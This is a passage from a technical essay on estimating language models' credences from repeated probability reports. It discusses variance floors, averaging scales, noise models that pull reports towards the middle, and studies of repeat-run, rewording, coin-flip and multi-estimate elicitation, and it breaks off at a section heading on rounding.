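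Changes in a credence can be much easier to measure than its level. Suppose the researcher asks about the bill fifty times with one wording, then adds a new poll to the prompt and asks fifty more times. If the wording error and the persistent error are the same both times, they cancel in the difference between the two averages. The remaining error is √(36/50 + 36/50) = 1.2 points, and more runs reduce it. Wang uses the same principle to compare models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Giving both models the same problems and averaging repeated answers cuts the smallest detectable difference from 11 percentage points to between 2 and 4. In the bill example, the errors don't fully cancel if the new poll also changes them, for instance by making the model more likely to state confident numbers.

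### Shared errors and the variance floor

The wording example is a case of a general rule about errors that reports share. Suppose each report's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the average has two parts: n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ², all divided by n². This simplifies to

variance of the average = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n.

The second term vanishes as n grows, but the first doesn't depend on n. It is the *variance floor*. With one wording, σ² is 64 + 36 = 100 and ρ is 0.64, so the floor is 64 and the average never gets more precise than 8 points. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, add the squared bias to get the full expected squared error:

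bias² + ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n.

The floor can't be determined from the scatter among the reports alone. Their expected sample variance is (1 − ρ)σ², which is 36 here, so for a given total error, reports that share more of it agree more closely.

Answers that follow the same reasoning text also share error. Smolin and Wilder found that differences between reasoning texts account for roughly half the variance. If the share is exactly half, answers that follow the same text have a correlation of 0.5, and n of them are equivalent to n/(1 + 0.5(n − 1)) independent answers. Ten such answers are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and the limit is 2 however many are collected, whereas ten runs that each generate their own reasoning give ten independent answers.

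Whether 1,000 runs count as 1,000 observations depends on what is being estimated. Lin objects to studies that treat 1,000 outputs from one model as 1,000 independent participants. Runs in fresh contexts are independent measurements of the mean report for one prompt. But they all share the error that comes from the prompt and the model's training, so they can't show how much the result would change with a different prompt or different training.

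A researcher who uses a single wording can't distinguish a floor from a persistent error, since both are fixed and unknown. Averaging over more wordings separates them, because it lowers the floor but leaves the persistent error unchanged. Comparing the average with the truth would reveal the persistent error directly, but a credence has no independent rating to compare with. Amin and colleagues could make this comparison because they asked models what share of a group would find an online comment toxic, and had ratings from at least 50 members of each group. One model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five group members' own ratings. Averaging several estimates from the same model improved accuracy only modestly, which Amin and colleagues attribute mainly to how little the estimates varied.

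Findings about crowds of forecasters don't carry over to repeated runs of one model. *The Effects of Averaging Subjective Probability Estimates Between and Within Judges* (Ariely, Au and colleagues, 2000) describes two theorems about averages of a growing number of estimates. The first applies when the judges' private confidence levels are independent given the true answer and some further conditions hold. With enough such judges, an average above 0.5 means the statement is almost certainly true, so even an average of 0.6 would be very strong evidence. The second applies when all the estimates come from one judge with one underlying confidence. Their average then converges to that judge's expected report, which may not be better calibrated than a single estimate. Repeated runs of one model are much closer to this second case, so an average of 0.6 from a million runs isn't a reason to be nearly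 certain.

### Which scale to average on

Suppose a model reports probabilities of 0.60 and 0.99 in two runs. The average of the probabilities is 0.795. In log-odds, the reports are 0.41 and 4.60, which average 2.50, and converting back gives a probability of 0.92. The difference of nearly 13 percentage points comes entirely from the choice of scale.

Each average is right for a different kind of noise. If

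report = credence + error

and the errors average zero, the mean probability converges to the credence. If instead

log-odds of report = log-odds of credence + error,

again with errors that average zero, the researcher should average the log-odds and convert the result back. Using the wrong scale leaves an error that more runs won't remove, as two cases with a credence of 0.9 show:

| Noise | The two equally likely reports | Mean of probabilities | Mean through log-odds |
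|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 up or down in probability | 0.81 and 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 1.5 up or down in log-odds | 0.67 and 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.90 |

When models reason before answering, the noise in their reports should be roughly additive in log-odds. By Bayes' theorem, a piece of evidence adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of a proposition, whatever the starting probability. If a model gives a poll too much weight in one run and too little in another, the errors will therefore be roughly additive in log-odds. Noise from randomly sampling the final digits need not follow this pattern, and noise from a model sometimes defaulting to 50% does not.

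Reports about many propositions can help to decide whether the noise is better modelled on the log-odds scale or the probability scale. Log-odds noise with a small standard deviation s gives reports around a probability p a standard deviation of about s × p(1 − p). With s = 0.5, that is about 12.5 percentage points at p = 0.5 and 4.5 at p = 0.9. Noise of a constant size on the probability scale would have the same standard deviation at both. A researcher can also check on which scale the reports scatter symmetrically. Neither check shows that the scatter is centred on the credence, because adding a constant to every log-odds would move the centre without changing the size or shape of the scatter on that scale.

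Log-odds averages are also fragile near the ends of the scale. A single report of 100% has infinite log-odds, so the researcher has to replace it with something slightly lower. If the only other report is 60%, replacing 100% with 99% gives an average of 92%, while replacing it with 99.9% gives 97%. This choice often matters for models that round to whole percentages or stop at a ceiling.

The median, the middle report in order of size, avoids some of these problems. With an odd number of reports, it is the same on both scales because converting to log-odds doesn't change their order. It converges to the credence if a report is as likely to be too high as too low, however far off the reports are. It is therefore a better choice than the mean when a few runs go badly wrong. If nine runs give 0.70 and one gives 0.05 because the model misread the question, the mean is 0.635 and the median is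 still 0.70. But when the errors follow a normal distribution, the median needs about 57% more runs than the mean for the same standard error. It also responds poorly to small changes in credence when a model uses only round numbers.

### Reports pulled towards the middle

Near the ends of the probability scale, errors can be larger in one direction than in the other. If a model's credence is 0.95, its report can be at most 0.05 too high but up to 0.95 too low. Large errors therefore tend to pull the average report towards the middle.

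Researchers of human judgment have studied this effect for decades, partly because it explains why some studies found people underconfident and others found them overconfident. In *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) reanalysed three studies and obtained both results from the same data by changing the method of analysis. A model in which random error disturbs people's true judgments could also produce both results.

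Noise in a judge's reports can make correct credences look underconfident or overconfident, depending on whether events are grouped by their true probability or by the reported one. In an invented example, a third of events have a probability of 0.9, a third 0.5 and a third 0.1, and the judge's credences are all correct. The judge reports the credence 80% of the time and otherwise gives a neighbouring value, choosing either neighbour equally often when there are two. Events with a probability of 0.9 then get an average report of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82, which looks underconfident. But only 86% of the events reported at 0.9 happen, because some of them have a probability of 0.5, and this looks overconfident.

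Costello and Watts (2014), in *Surprisingly Rational*, propose a specific mechanism, which later work calls Probability Theory plus Noise. A person estimates how likely an event is by recalling m past episodes and counting those in which it happened. Each episode has a small chance d of being misread, in either direction. If θ is the share an error-free count would give, the count includes a fraction 1 − d of the episodes that contain the event and a fraction d of those that don't. The average report is therefore

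(1 − d)θ + d(1 − θ) = (1 − 2d)θ + d.

At θ = 0.5, the two kinds of mistake cancel on average. At θ = 0.9, the person has nine times as many episodes they could miss as episodes they could wrongly count, so the average falls below 0.9. With d = 0.1, it converges to 0.82, and repeating the estimate more times does not correct the error.

*The Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sanborn and Chater, 2020) derives the same kind of pull without any misreading. In its model, a person remembers or imagines N cases and finds that the event happens in S of them. Estimating the probability as S/N gives answers that are too extreme when N is small. For example, someone who remembers only one throw at a coconut, which hit, would conclude that every throw hits. The person therefore combines the sample with a prior, a distribution over possible probabilities held before seeing any cases.

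Zhu and colleagues use a symmetric beta distribution, Beta(b, b), as the prior. It has the same effect as adding b imaginary successes and b imaginary failures to the sample. The updated distribution is Beta(b + S, b + N − S), and the person reports its mean:

report = (S + b)/(N + 2b).

With b = 1, one hit in one throw gives 2/3 instead of 1. Each case has probability θ of containing the event, so S averages Nθ over many repetitions, and the average report is

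N/(N + 2b) × θ + b/(N + 2b).

This is the formula from Probability Theory plus Noise with d = b/(N + 2b). For N = 10, b = 1 and θ = 0.9, the average converges to (10/12) × 0.9 + 1/12 = 0.833.

Averaging more reports doesn't remove the prior's effect, because the prior enters every report. A hundred reports, each based on ten cases, average about 0.833. One report based on all thousand cases would average (900 + 1)/(1,000 + 2) = 0.899. The size of the prior's effect depends on N, the number of cases behind each report, but the researcher controls only the number of reports.

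In both models, θ is what the person would report without the distortion, so it plays the role of the credence. It can be wrong about the world. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024), which applies both models to language models, gives the example of someone whose underlying probabilities for a fair coin are 0.6 for heads and 0.4 for tails. Removing the distortion would recover 0.6, which is still wrong for a fair coin.

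Much evidence shows that human probability reports are pulled towards the middle, but there is less agreement about why. Costello and Watts tested their account with the expression P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B), which equals zero under probability theory. In their model, all four estimates have the same offset d, and the offsets cancel because two estimates are added and two are subtracted. When the expression was calculated from people's estimates, it averaged close to zero, even though the separate estimates were biased. This is hard to explain if people use unrelated rules of thumb for each estimate.

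Crupi and Tentori (2016) question whether the noise model explains the best-known biases. One difficulty is the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge "A and B" more probable than A alone. The simplest version of the model allows this error in at most half of judgments, but over 80% of participants made it in some versions of an experiment about a woman called Linda. Costello and Watts reply that better-controlled experiments generally find rates of about 50% or lower.

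The same average can arise without sampling or misreading. Suppose a language model reports its credence of 0.9 in five of six runs and 0.5 in the other. The mean is (5/6) × 0.9 + (1/6) × 0.5 = 0.833, as before, but here the median equals the credence, 0.9. In the Bayesian Sampler with N = 10 and b = 1, the reports can take eleven values, from 1/12 to 11/12 in steps of 1/12, and neither the mean nor the most common value is guaranteed to equal θ. A researcher therefore needs to look at the whole distribution of reports before choosing a correction.

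### Undoing the pull

If the offset d is known, the researcher can reverse the formula:

credence = (mean report − d)/(1 − 2d).

In the example, d is 1/12, or about 0.083, so the estimate is (0.833 − 0.083)/(1 − 0.167) = 0.9. The correction also multiplies the standard error by 1/(1 − 2d), which is 1.2 here.

It relies on several assumptions:

- The pull is towards 0.5. A model that treats 0.2 as its default for bills needs a different formula.
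- The offset is the same for this question as for the questions that supplied it.
- Nothing else shifts the reports. A general tendency to add 5 points would survive the correction and grow to 6.
- The researcher averages probabilities, since the formula doesn't hold for averages of log-odds.

An error in the assumed offset causes an error in the recovered credence. A mean report of 0.833 gives a credence of 0.87 if the researcher assumes an offset of 0.05, and 0.92 with an offset of 0.10. Zhu and colleagues fitted a prior to the probability phrases in a large collection of English texts and obtained b = 0.27 instead of 1, which makes the offset only 0.026 with ten cases per report. Some overestimates of the offset are easy to detect. For example, an offset of 0.083 implies that no mean report can exceed 0.917, so a well-measured mean of 0.95 rules it out.

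The mean reports for one event can't reveal the offset, because 0.833 fits a credence of 0.9 with an offset of 0.083 as well as a credence of 0.833 with no offset. Asking for the probability that the event won't happen doesn't help either. If the credences in the event and its negation sum to 1, the average reports do too:

(1 − 2d)θ + d + (1 − 2d)(1 − θ) + d = 1.

A researcher can calculate the offset d from a question with more than two possible outcomes. If exactly one of k outcomes must happen and the credences sum to 1, the average reports sum to 1 + (k − 2)d. With four candidates for a job and an offset of 0.083, they would sum to 1.167. This method works only if the model assesses each candidate separately and the pull stays towards 0.5. If the model instead starts from a default of 0.25 for each of the four candidates, the reports can sum to 1 even though every one is distorted.

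In the Bayesian Sampler, the mean report depends on N and b only through their ratio, so at θ = 0.9, N = 10 with b = 1 and N = 20 with b = 2 both give a mean of 0.833. The scatter of the reports can distinguish these cases. Zhu and Griffiths show that the variance is Nθ(1 − θ)/(N + 2b)², which gives a standard deviation of 7.9 percentage points in the first case and 5.6 in the second. Inferring N and b this way is risky for a language model because temperature also affects the scatter.

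Compound events need a larger correction. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people consider fewer cases when they must check two things about each one. If b = 1, considering five cases instead of ten raises the offset from 0.083 to 0.143. If the credence in A is 0.10 and the credence in "A and B" is 0.09, the average reports would be 0.167 for A and 0.207 for the conjunction. Averaging would therefore produce a conjunction fallacy that is absent from the credences. Correcting both averages with the offset for simple events would still leave the conjunction above A.

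For conditional probabilities, the correction depends on which theory is right. In Probability Theory plus Noise, a person estimates how likely ice is on a frosty day by counting the remembered days that seem both icy and frosty, then dividing by the number that seem frosty. Misreadings affect both counts. In the Bayesian Sampler, Zhu and colleagues instead assume that the person imagines only frosty days, so the ordinary formula applies. Suppose 10% of days are icy, 10% are frosty and 8% are both, so the conditional probability is 0.8. With an offset of 0.083, Probability Theory plus Noise gives a typical estimate of about 0.46, and the Bayesian Sampler gives 0.75.

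Zhu and colleagues used this difference to compare the theories. In one experiment, 59 participants estimated probabilities for closely related weather descriptions, such as "icy" and "frosty". Across two experiments, the Bayesian Sampler predicted average judgments better, but which theory better fitted the spread of individual answers depended on how many cases the researchers assumed people considered. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sundh and colleagues, 2023) later extended the Bayesian Sampler to cases that depend on one another, as when one remembered example brings a similar one to mind.

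### When an average recovers a credence

The average of a model's reports converges to its credence when these conditions hold:

1. The model has a single credence in the proposition, which stays the same in every run. If the credence changes with the reasoning or the wording, the average is a mean of several credences.

2. The reports depend on the credence. A model that answers 70% to every question about a bill has a very stable average, but the average would be the same whatever the model believed.

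3. Every prompt asks about the same proposition and supplies the same evidence.

4. The errors average zero on the scale the researcher uses for averaging. A researcher can do without this condition only by knowing the size and form of the persistent error from some other source, as in the correction for a pull towards 0.5.

5. The errors that reports share also average out. This takes many wordings as well as many runs, and a fresh reasoning text for each run.

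6. The reports have one centre and not two. Suppose half the runs take "this year" to mean the calendar year and report about 0.2, while the other half take it to mean the next twelve months and report about 0.9. The average is 0.55, which is the model's credence in neither proposition. A histogram of the reports would usually reveal the problem, and the researcher should then split the question in two.

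## Experiments that ask the same question again

The simplest way to see how much a model's reports scatter is to send it the same prompt several times. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (Fezzi, 2026) did this with forecasts of whether Phase 3 cancer trials would be completed. Each prompt described a trial's design, including its drugs, endpoints and eligibility criteria, and asked for a whole number from 0 to 100. Four models answered the prompts for 150 trials six times each, in fresh contexts. Each model's median standard deviation was between 1.8 and 2.2 percentage points, so for a typical trial the average of six runs would usually lie within 2 points of the mean report.

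The median change in DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's forecasts was small, but it is a poor summary of how they varied. Across the six runs, 43% of the forecasts never changed, while 21% (38% of those that did change) jumped between 0 and 100.

Suppose three runs for one trial give 0 and three give 100. If the model reasons its way to a firm conclusion each time, it is certain in half the runs that the trial will finish and certain in the other half that it won't. The mean of 50 then doesn't match the model's credence in any run.

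Alternatively, the model might be unsure in every run but report the likelier outcome as if it were certain. The mean report is then the percentage of runs in which the model favors the outcome, which depends on the noise in its reasoning as well as on its credence. For example, if the credence is 55% and the reasoning shifts it up or down with a standard deviation of 10 points, a model that reports 100 whenever the result is above 50%, and 0 otherwise, will report 100 in 69% of runs. With a standard deviation of 5 points, it will report 100 in 84% of runs. The mean report would be 69 or 84, far above the credence of 55%, although it would be accurate if the credence were 50%.

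Fezzi's data don't show which of these happened. DeepSeek produced about 4,600 tokens per call, including its reasoning, against about 230 for Claude Opus 5.5, so its runs had many more chances to diverge. DeepSeek also answered exactly 0 or 100 in 85% of the 675 trials in the main test, so many of the forecasts that never changed were probably extreme too.

Noise of this kind can produce false findings. In an earlier set of forecasts, DeepSeek ranked the most recently reported trials slightly more accurately when the prompt left out the number of patients enrolled. When Fezzi collected the forecasts again, DeepSeek ranked those trials clearly less accurately without that number.

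### How typical the small scatter is

Results from other repeat tests are mostly consistent with Fezzi's median. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) describes a system that breaks a question into factors and estimates how strongly each one should move the forecast. The system ran five times on 50 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini. The final probabilities had a standard deviation below 10 points for 94% to 96% of the questions. The steps behind them were a little less consistent. When the same factor came up in several runs, its direction, for or against the event, was the same in 86% to 88% of cases.

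*CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) made three identical requests for each of 6,075 survey forecasts. About 96% of the variance was between forecasts, and 4% was between repeated requests for the same forecast. The 96% figure is a reliability, so it depends on how much the forecasts differ from one another. If forecasts of events had a standard deviation of 20 points across questions, a reliability of 0.96 would mean run-to-run noise of about 4 points.

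If two runs over the same questions are equally noisy, the correlation between them also estimates the reliability of a single run. Fezzi's two collections, made within about a week of each other, correlated at 0.96 for Claude Opus 5.5, 0.89 for GPT-5.5 and 0.67 for DeepSeek. These figures probably underestimate reliability slightly, because the first collection extracted the numbers less carefully and left one field of the prompt empty.

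A model's confidence in its own answers may be noisier than its confidence about outside events. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), two sets of confidence ratings for the same questions correlated at 0.63. The second prompt included the answers the model had written the first time, so this wasn't an exact repeat. If 0.63 is the reliability of one rating, the average of five would have a reliability of about 0.9.

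All of this assumes that every run draws from the same distribution. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) points out that researchers who average repeated queries rarely test this, and that if the distribution shifts over time, there is no single value for the average to estimate. A provider can also replace the model. Between Fezzi's two collections, Google began serving Gemini 3.6 Flash to anyone who requested Gemini 3.5 Flash, so averaging runs from both weeks would have mixed results from two models.

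### Rewording the question and the request for confidence

A prompt that asks for an answer and a confidence has two parts that a researcher can reword, with very different effects. *Calibration Is Not Enough* tested 11 models on four sets of factual questions. It kept each question fixed and used ten versions of the surrounding instruction, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". It turned off random sampling and compared confidence only across versions that had led to equivalent answers. This restriction matters because most studies that change the prompt also change the answer whose confidence they measure, as *Same Answer, Different Confidence* notes.

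With these controls, the stated confidence had a mean standard deviation of 1.4 points across instructions. It rose to 8.7 points when the request for confidence itself changed. Part of that increase may come from the response scale, since some of the confidence prompts allow different ranges of numbers.

| What changed between reports | Source | Typical standard deviation, in points |
|---|---|---|
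| Nothing except the run | Fezzi | 1.8 to 2.2 |
| The model's answer, with the same meaning | *Calibration Is Not Enough* | 0 to 2 |
| The instruction to answer | *Calibration Is Not Enough* | 1.4 |
| The request for confidence | *Calibration Is Not Enough* | 8.7 |

The comparison suggests that wording usually contributes more variation than repeated runs do, but only when the wording that changes is the request for confidence. The standard deviation is 8.7 points across wordings and 2 across runs, a ratio of about 19 in variance. This ratio deserves little weight because the two figures come from different models and different kinds of question. A proper test would send one model several wordings, each several times, as in Kishore's design for ratings. For a model like DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, repeated runs could easily be the larger source of variation.

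Rewording a prompt can shift individual reports without much changing a score averaged over many questions, because the shifts can cancel out, as with Messing's safety benchmark. *I-CALM* (2026) gave GPT-4o mini four paraphrases of a prompt and obtained nearly the same Brier score from each, between about 0.33 and 0.35. That is reassuring for anyone who wants to compare models, but it doesn't show that individual reports were stable. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* asked for confidence once as a decimal and once as a percentage. Its measures of overconfidence moved by less than 10 points for four of five small models, but these measures are also averages over hundreds of questions.

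The same experiment shows that a wording can fail almost completely. With one paraphrase of the task, Mistral-7B gave a usable confidence number on only 0.2% of items in one dataset, 0.6% in another and 4.6% in a third. It did much better with most other wordings. A researcher who averages over five wordings and discards unreadable answers may be averaging over four without noticing.

Larger changes of format can remove most of the agreement. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* asked five Qwen2.5 models, all with 7 billion parameters or fewer, about the same questions in three ways:

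- a number from 0 to 100;
- one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea";
- a choice between answering and passing, with one point for a correct answer, minus two for a wrong one and zero for a pass.

The researchers had said in advance that they would require rank correlations of at least 0.60. They found correlations of 0.13 between numbers and labels, as mentioned earlier, −0.07 between numbers and choices, and 0.25 between labels and choices. The numbers were the weakest of the three measures, probably because 87% of them were 90 or higher. In the choice format, answering has a positive expected score only if the chance of being right is above two thirds. Yet the models declined to answer 27% of the questions for which they had reported 90 or more. These are small models from 2024, and the choice format also requires them to understand the scoring rule.

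### Wordings that all push the same way

Averaging over wordings helps only if some raise the report and others lower it. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) added criticism, approval or irrelevant cues to its prompts. All three raised the model's stated confidence and weakened its association with the token probabilities. Suppose a researcher makes a third of the prompts critical, a third approving and a third neutral. If criticism adds 6 points and approval adds 9, the average will be 5 points higher than with neutral prompts alone, however many prompts the researcher sends. The model's reports also rose when examples in the prompt showed very high confidence scores.

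Reports can also be stable because they barely change, even when the model's answer does. *Calibration Is Not Enough* measured how much more a model's confidence differed between answers with different meanings than between equivalent answers. The average difference was 0.03 on one set of science questions and 0.07 on questions about less familiar facts. For example, a model that answers "Paris" in one run and "Lyon" in another is about equally confident in each, though they can't both be right. On the second set, rewording the instruction moved stated confidence by only 2 points, but stated confidence was 61 points away from accuracy on average.

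A low standard deviation is weak evidence of a credence unless the reports also change in response to relevant evidence. For ordinary events, they often do. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) gave three model configurations sentences that made a hypothesis more or less likely. The strengthening sentences raised the average report by 14 to 26 points, depending on the configuration, and the weakening ones lowered it by 21 to 26. The locally run models' reports were unchanged after 16% to 29% of the sentences, which may reflect rounding or a real failure to update.

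### Coin flips and answer frequencies

When a model's forecasts are all 0 or 100, their average is an answer frequency, the percentage of forecasts that are 100. This frequency doesn't depend on the model's skill at stating numbers. But it equals the model's credence only if the model gives each answer in proportion to its credence in that answer, and experiments with coin flips show that models have difficulty doing this even when the prompt gives the probability.

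In *Flipping Against All Odds*, Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025) tested whether Llama 3.1 70B could recognise a probability. They used a program to simulate 100 flips of a biased coin and asked the model whether the flips came from a coin with a given bias. The model was usually right. They then asked it to produce the flips itself, one per call, and put the results through the same test. Except when the probability was 0 or 1, the model's flips often failed to match the bias it was given, and they contained too many ones.

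The main experiment covered every probability from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, with 100 separate calls for each. The four phrasings of the prompt stated the chance of a one, the chance of a zero, or both. Averaged over these phrasings, the share of ones differed from the stated probability by about 20 percentage points in each of the four models tested. A perfect random generator would miss by about 3 points with 100 flips, so chance explains little of the gap. With Llama, the average gap was 25 points when the prompt mentioned only the chance of a one, and 12 with the best phrasing. No phrasing was best for all the models. Reasoning before each flip made little difference to Llama's results and did not consistently improve those of the two other models tested this way.

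The gap seems to come from generating the flips rather than from misunderstanding the probability. Xiao and colleagues had a computer flip a fair coin and asked the model only whether to accept each result. To imitate a coin that lands on one 80% of the time, the model should accept all of the ones and a quarter of the zeros. This method cut Llama's average gap across all probabilities to 6 points.

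This adds a second problem for measuring credences. The first, described earlier, is that a model with credence 0.6 may give the more likely answer every time. A researcher might try to avoid that by telling the model to answer "yes" as often as its confidence warrants. If the model's frequency were then off by 20 points, as it was with coins, a credence of 0.6 could appear as a frequency of 0.8. The effect of phrasing also suggests that the frequencies of "yes" answers to "Will the bill pass?" and "Will the bill fail?" might not add up to 1.

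The models in this experiment date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well be better at flipping a coin on request. That task also differs from answering a question the model is unsure about, where answer frequencies can still be informative. In the Qwen2.5 experiment, agreement among ten sampled answers separated correct answers from wrong ones about twice as well as stated confidence did, on a standard measure. An answer frequency of 0.8 may therefore be good evidence that the model is surer than it is at 0.6, even if neither number is its credence.

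### Asking again in the same conversation

Each request so far began in a fresh context. In a continuing conversation, the input for each new answer includes the model's earlier answers. If the model has already reported 70%, it may repeat the figure just to be consistent, and ten identical reports may then contain no more information than the first. Answers sampled separately after the same reasoning text are also dependent, even though none has the others in its context.

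An unstated choice can also change within a conversation. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) told models to secretly pick one of ten numbers and answer yes-or-no questions about it. After each turn, they asked which number the model had picked in a copy of the conversation, so the answer never entered the original. GPT-4o's pick changed on 43% of turns, and on 23% in a version with named things instead of numbers. Every model tested, all from 2024 and 2025, changed its pick at least once in 94% or more of its dialogues.

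This is less worrying for credences than it may seem. Nothing in a model's weights favours one secret number over another, so the pick lasts only if the model stores it in the conversation. A credence about the bill doesn't need to be stored, because the model can work it out again from the same weights and evidence. However, the experiment shows that a model's answer to "what did you pick?" may be a new choice presented as a memory, and its answer to "how confident were you before?" could have the same problem.

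### Predictive resampling

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, make use of the dependence between answers. In their method, *prompted predictive resampling*, they prompt a model to keep answering the same multiple-choice question, one letter per line. Before each new letter, they read the probability of every option from the output layer, so they track token probabilities rather than probabilities the model reports. They ask whether these probabilities form a *martingale*, a sequence whose expected later values always equal its current value.

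An urn gives a simple example of a martingale. It starts with six balls marked B and four marked with other letters. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another with the same letter. The probability of drawing B is 0.60 at first. It rises to 7/11 = 0.636 after a B and falls to 6/11 = 0.545 after any other letter. The average of the two, weighted by how likely each is, is

0.60 × 0.636 + 0.40 × 0.545 = 0.60.

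Each draw moves the probability, but nobody could have predicted in which direction it would move on average.

Suppose a model's probability of answering B rises from 0.60 to 0.75 after it has written a B, and stays at 0.60 after any other letter. Its expected probability after one answer is then 0.60 × 0.75 + 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.69, which is predictably higher than 0.60. This is incoherent if the probabilities express a belief about the right answer. The model's own random answers provide no new evidence about the question, and a person who expects their credence to average 0.69 after the next answer should already have a credence of 0.69.

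Kim and colleagues found such a drift in Llama-3.1-8B on a commonsense question. Averaged over many sequences, the probabilities shifted markedly over about the first five answers and then levelled off. Levelling off is necessary for a martingale but doesn't prove one, because individual sequences can behave incoherently while their average stays constant. The early drift shrank when the prompt included *seed answers*, which the same model had given to the question in separate, ordinary calls. The researchers tentatively suggest that a list of earlier answers shows the model how varied its answers are. Five identical letters suggest certainty and a mix suggests doubt, but one or two letters are too few to show much.

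They conclude that the model has a coherent "true" belief that it can't reach immediately. Their accuracy figures for Llama-3.1-8B make this hard to accept:

| Method | TinyMMLU | AI2-ARC | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking once, directly | 61.2% | 80.5% | 78.0% |
| Repeated answers, no seeds | 46.0% | 62.6% | 50.0% |
| Repeated answers, one seed | 59.2% | 77.8% | 74.0% |
| Repeated answers, five seeds | 61.2% | 80.7% | 78.0% |

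On CommonsenseQA, accuracy falls from 78% to 50% without seeds, so the model's favourite answer must have changed from right to wrong on at least 28% of the questions. Some of this may come from the instruction to answer repeatedly rather than from the drift, but either way the stable result isn't what the model favoured when asked directly. Five seeds restore the original accuracy, as expected, since the seeds are samples of the original answers. Because the same model and questions lead to different stable results with and without seeds, stability can't show which result, if either, is the credence.

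A single long sequence would be a poor measure of the starting probability, even for a perfectly coherent model. The early draws determine where the share of B balls in the urn eventually settles. Across many urns that all start at 0.60, the final shares average 0.60 with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. One urn may settle at 0.45 and another at 0.75, and a thousand further draws would not return either share to 0.60. Recovering the starting value takes many separate sequences, and Kim and colleagues do average over several. It is simpler, though, to read the probability before the first answer.

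Kim and colleagues also trained models to make their early probabilities match their later ones, which greatly reduced the drift. This could help build a more coherent model. But training changes the model, so its new probabilities don't show what the old model believed.

### Several estimates in one answer

A cheaper alternative to repeated calls is to ask for several estimates at once. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, gives an example with a man called Tomasz, who spends his weekends hiking and recording birds. Asked directly how likely it is that he drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club, a GPT-6.1 model reported 2%. In a separate call, it gave five estimates with weights:

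| Estimate | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

The weighted average is 1.9% and the plain average is 2.3%. The five estimates are clearly not independent attempts, because they come in rising order, which five different numbers drawn independently would do only one time in 120. The model seems instead to start from a central value and write a range around it.

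To find out whether this format helps, Jhang ran a preregistered experiment, with the tests fixed before the data came in. Four models solved two kinds of problem with known correct probabilities. One kind required Bayes' theorem. The other required averaging the success rates of two groups, and came in pairs that stated the same facts once as success rates and once as failure rates. These are the average errors, in percentage points:

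| Format | Error on Bayesian problems | Error on group problems | Gap between the two statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direct estimate | 5.05 | 7.89 | 9.22 |
| Arithmetic in steps, then one estimate | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Several estimates without weights | 7.75 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Several estimates with weights | 10.51 | 2.13 | 4.04 |

Asking for weights raised the three measures by 2.75, 2.05 and 3.88 points. Jhang then compared the weighted and plain averages of the numbers in the answers that included weights. Applying the weights lowered each measure by less than 0.07 points. The harm therefore came almost entirely from the request, which led the models to write worse estimates.

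Weights sometimes matter more. In an earlier stage of the project, weighting the estimates of Claude Sonnet 5.5 reduced its error on Bayesian problems from 5.89 to 0.88 points. This can happen when a model lists some poor estimates but gives them little weight. In the preregistered experiment, the estimates within an answer seem to have shared most of their error. On Bayesian problems, the top estimate alone had an error of 10.63 points, and averaging reduced it by only 0.12 points.

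Asking for several estimates instead of one direct estimate made the Bayesian answers worse and the group answers much better. The group answers may have improved because a longer response gives a model room to calculate a simple weighted average correctly. That would also explain why working through the arithmetic beat every other format. If so, the improvement has little to do with averaging out noise.

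In 2008, the psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler reported that averaging several estimates from one person can be more accurate than relying on a single one, an effect known as the *crowd within*. Jhang points out that researchers who study it in people separate the guesses in time, whereas a model writes all its estimates in one go. Guesses written together probably share more of their error, and averaging can't remove the shared error.

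Fresh contexts are a closer equivalent to a delay, since the model has no access to its earlier guess. But most of the models in Fezzi's audit gave nearly the same forecast each time, which leaves little variation for averaging to cancel. Tests against real outcomes could show whether averaging makes forecasts more accurate, but greater accuracy wouldn't show that the average is closer to the credence. In the invented case of the bill, the credence was 0.60 and the correct probability 0.45, so moving the average from 0.60 to 0.50 would make it more accurate but further from the credence.

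## Rounding, ceilings and probability words

The response scale can lose information that averaging cannot recover. If a model reports 95% whenever its credence is between 0.90 and 0.99, a thousand reports of 95% fit every credence in that range equally well.

In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) gave six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, questions about general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions, and asked for a whole-number confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 100 on 68% of the questions, but only 79% of those answers were correct.

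People also round to multiples of five, and listeners usually take such numbers as approximate, according to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how people and models express uncertainty. So 95% from a person often means "somewhere in the nineties". A model's 95% might mean the same, or it might reflect how often "95" appears in the training text. Dai and Wang favour the second explanation, partly because the models kept choosing multiples of five on scales where those numbers had no special meaning.

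### When averaging undoes rounding

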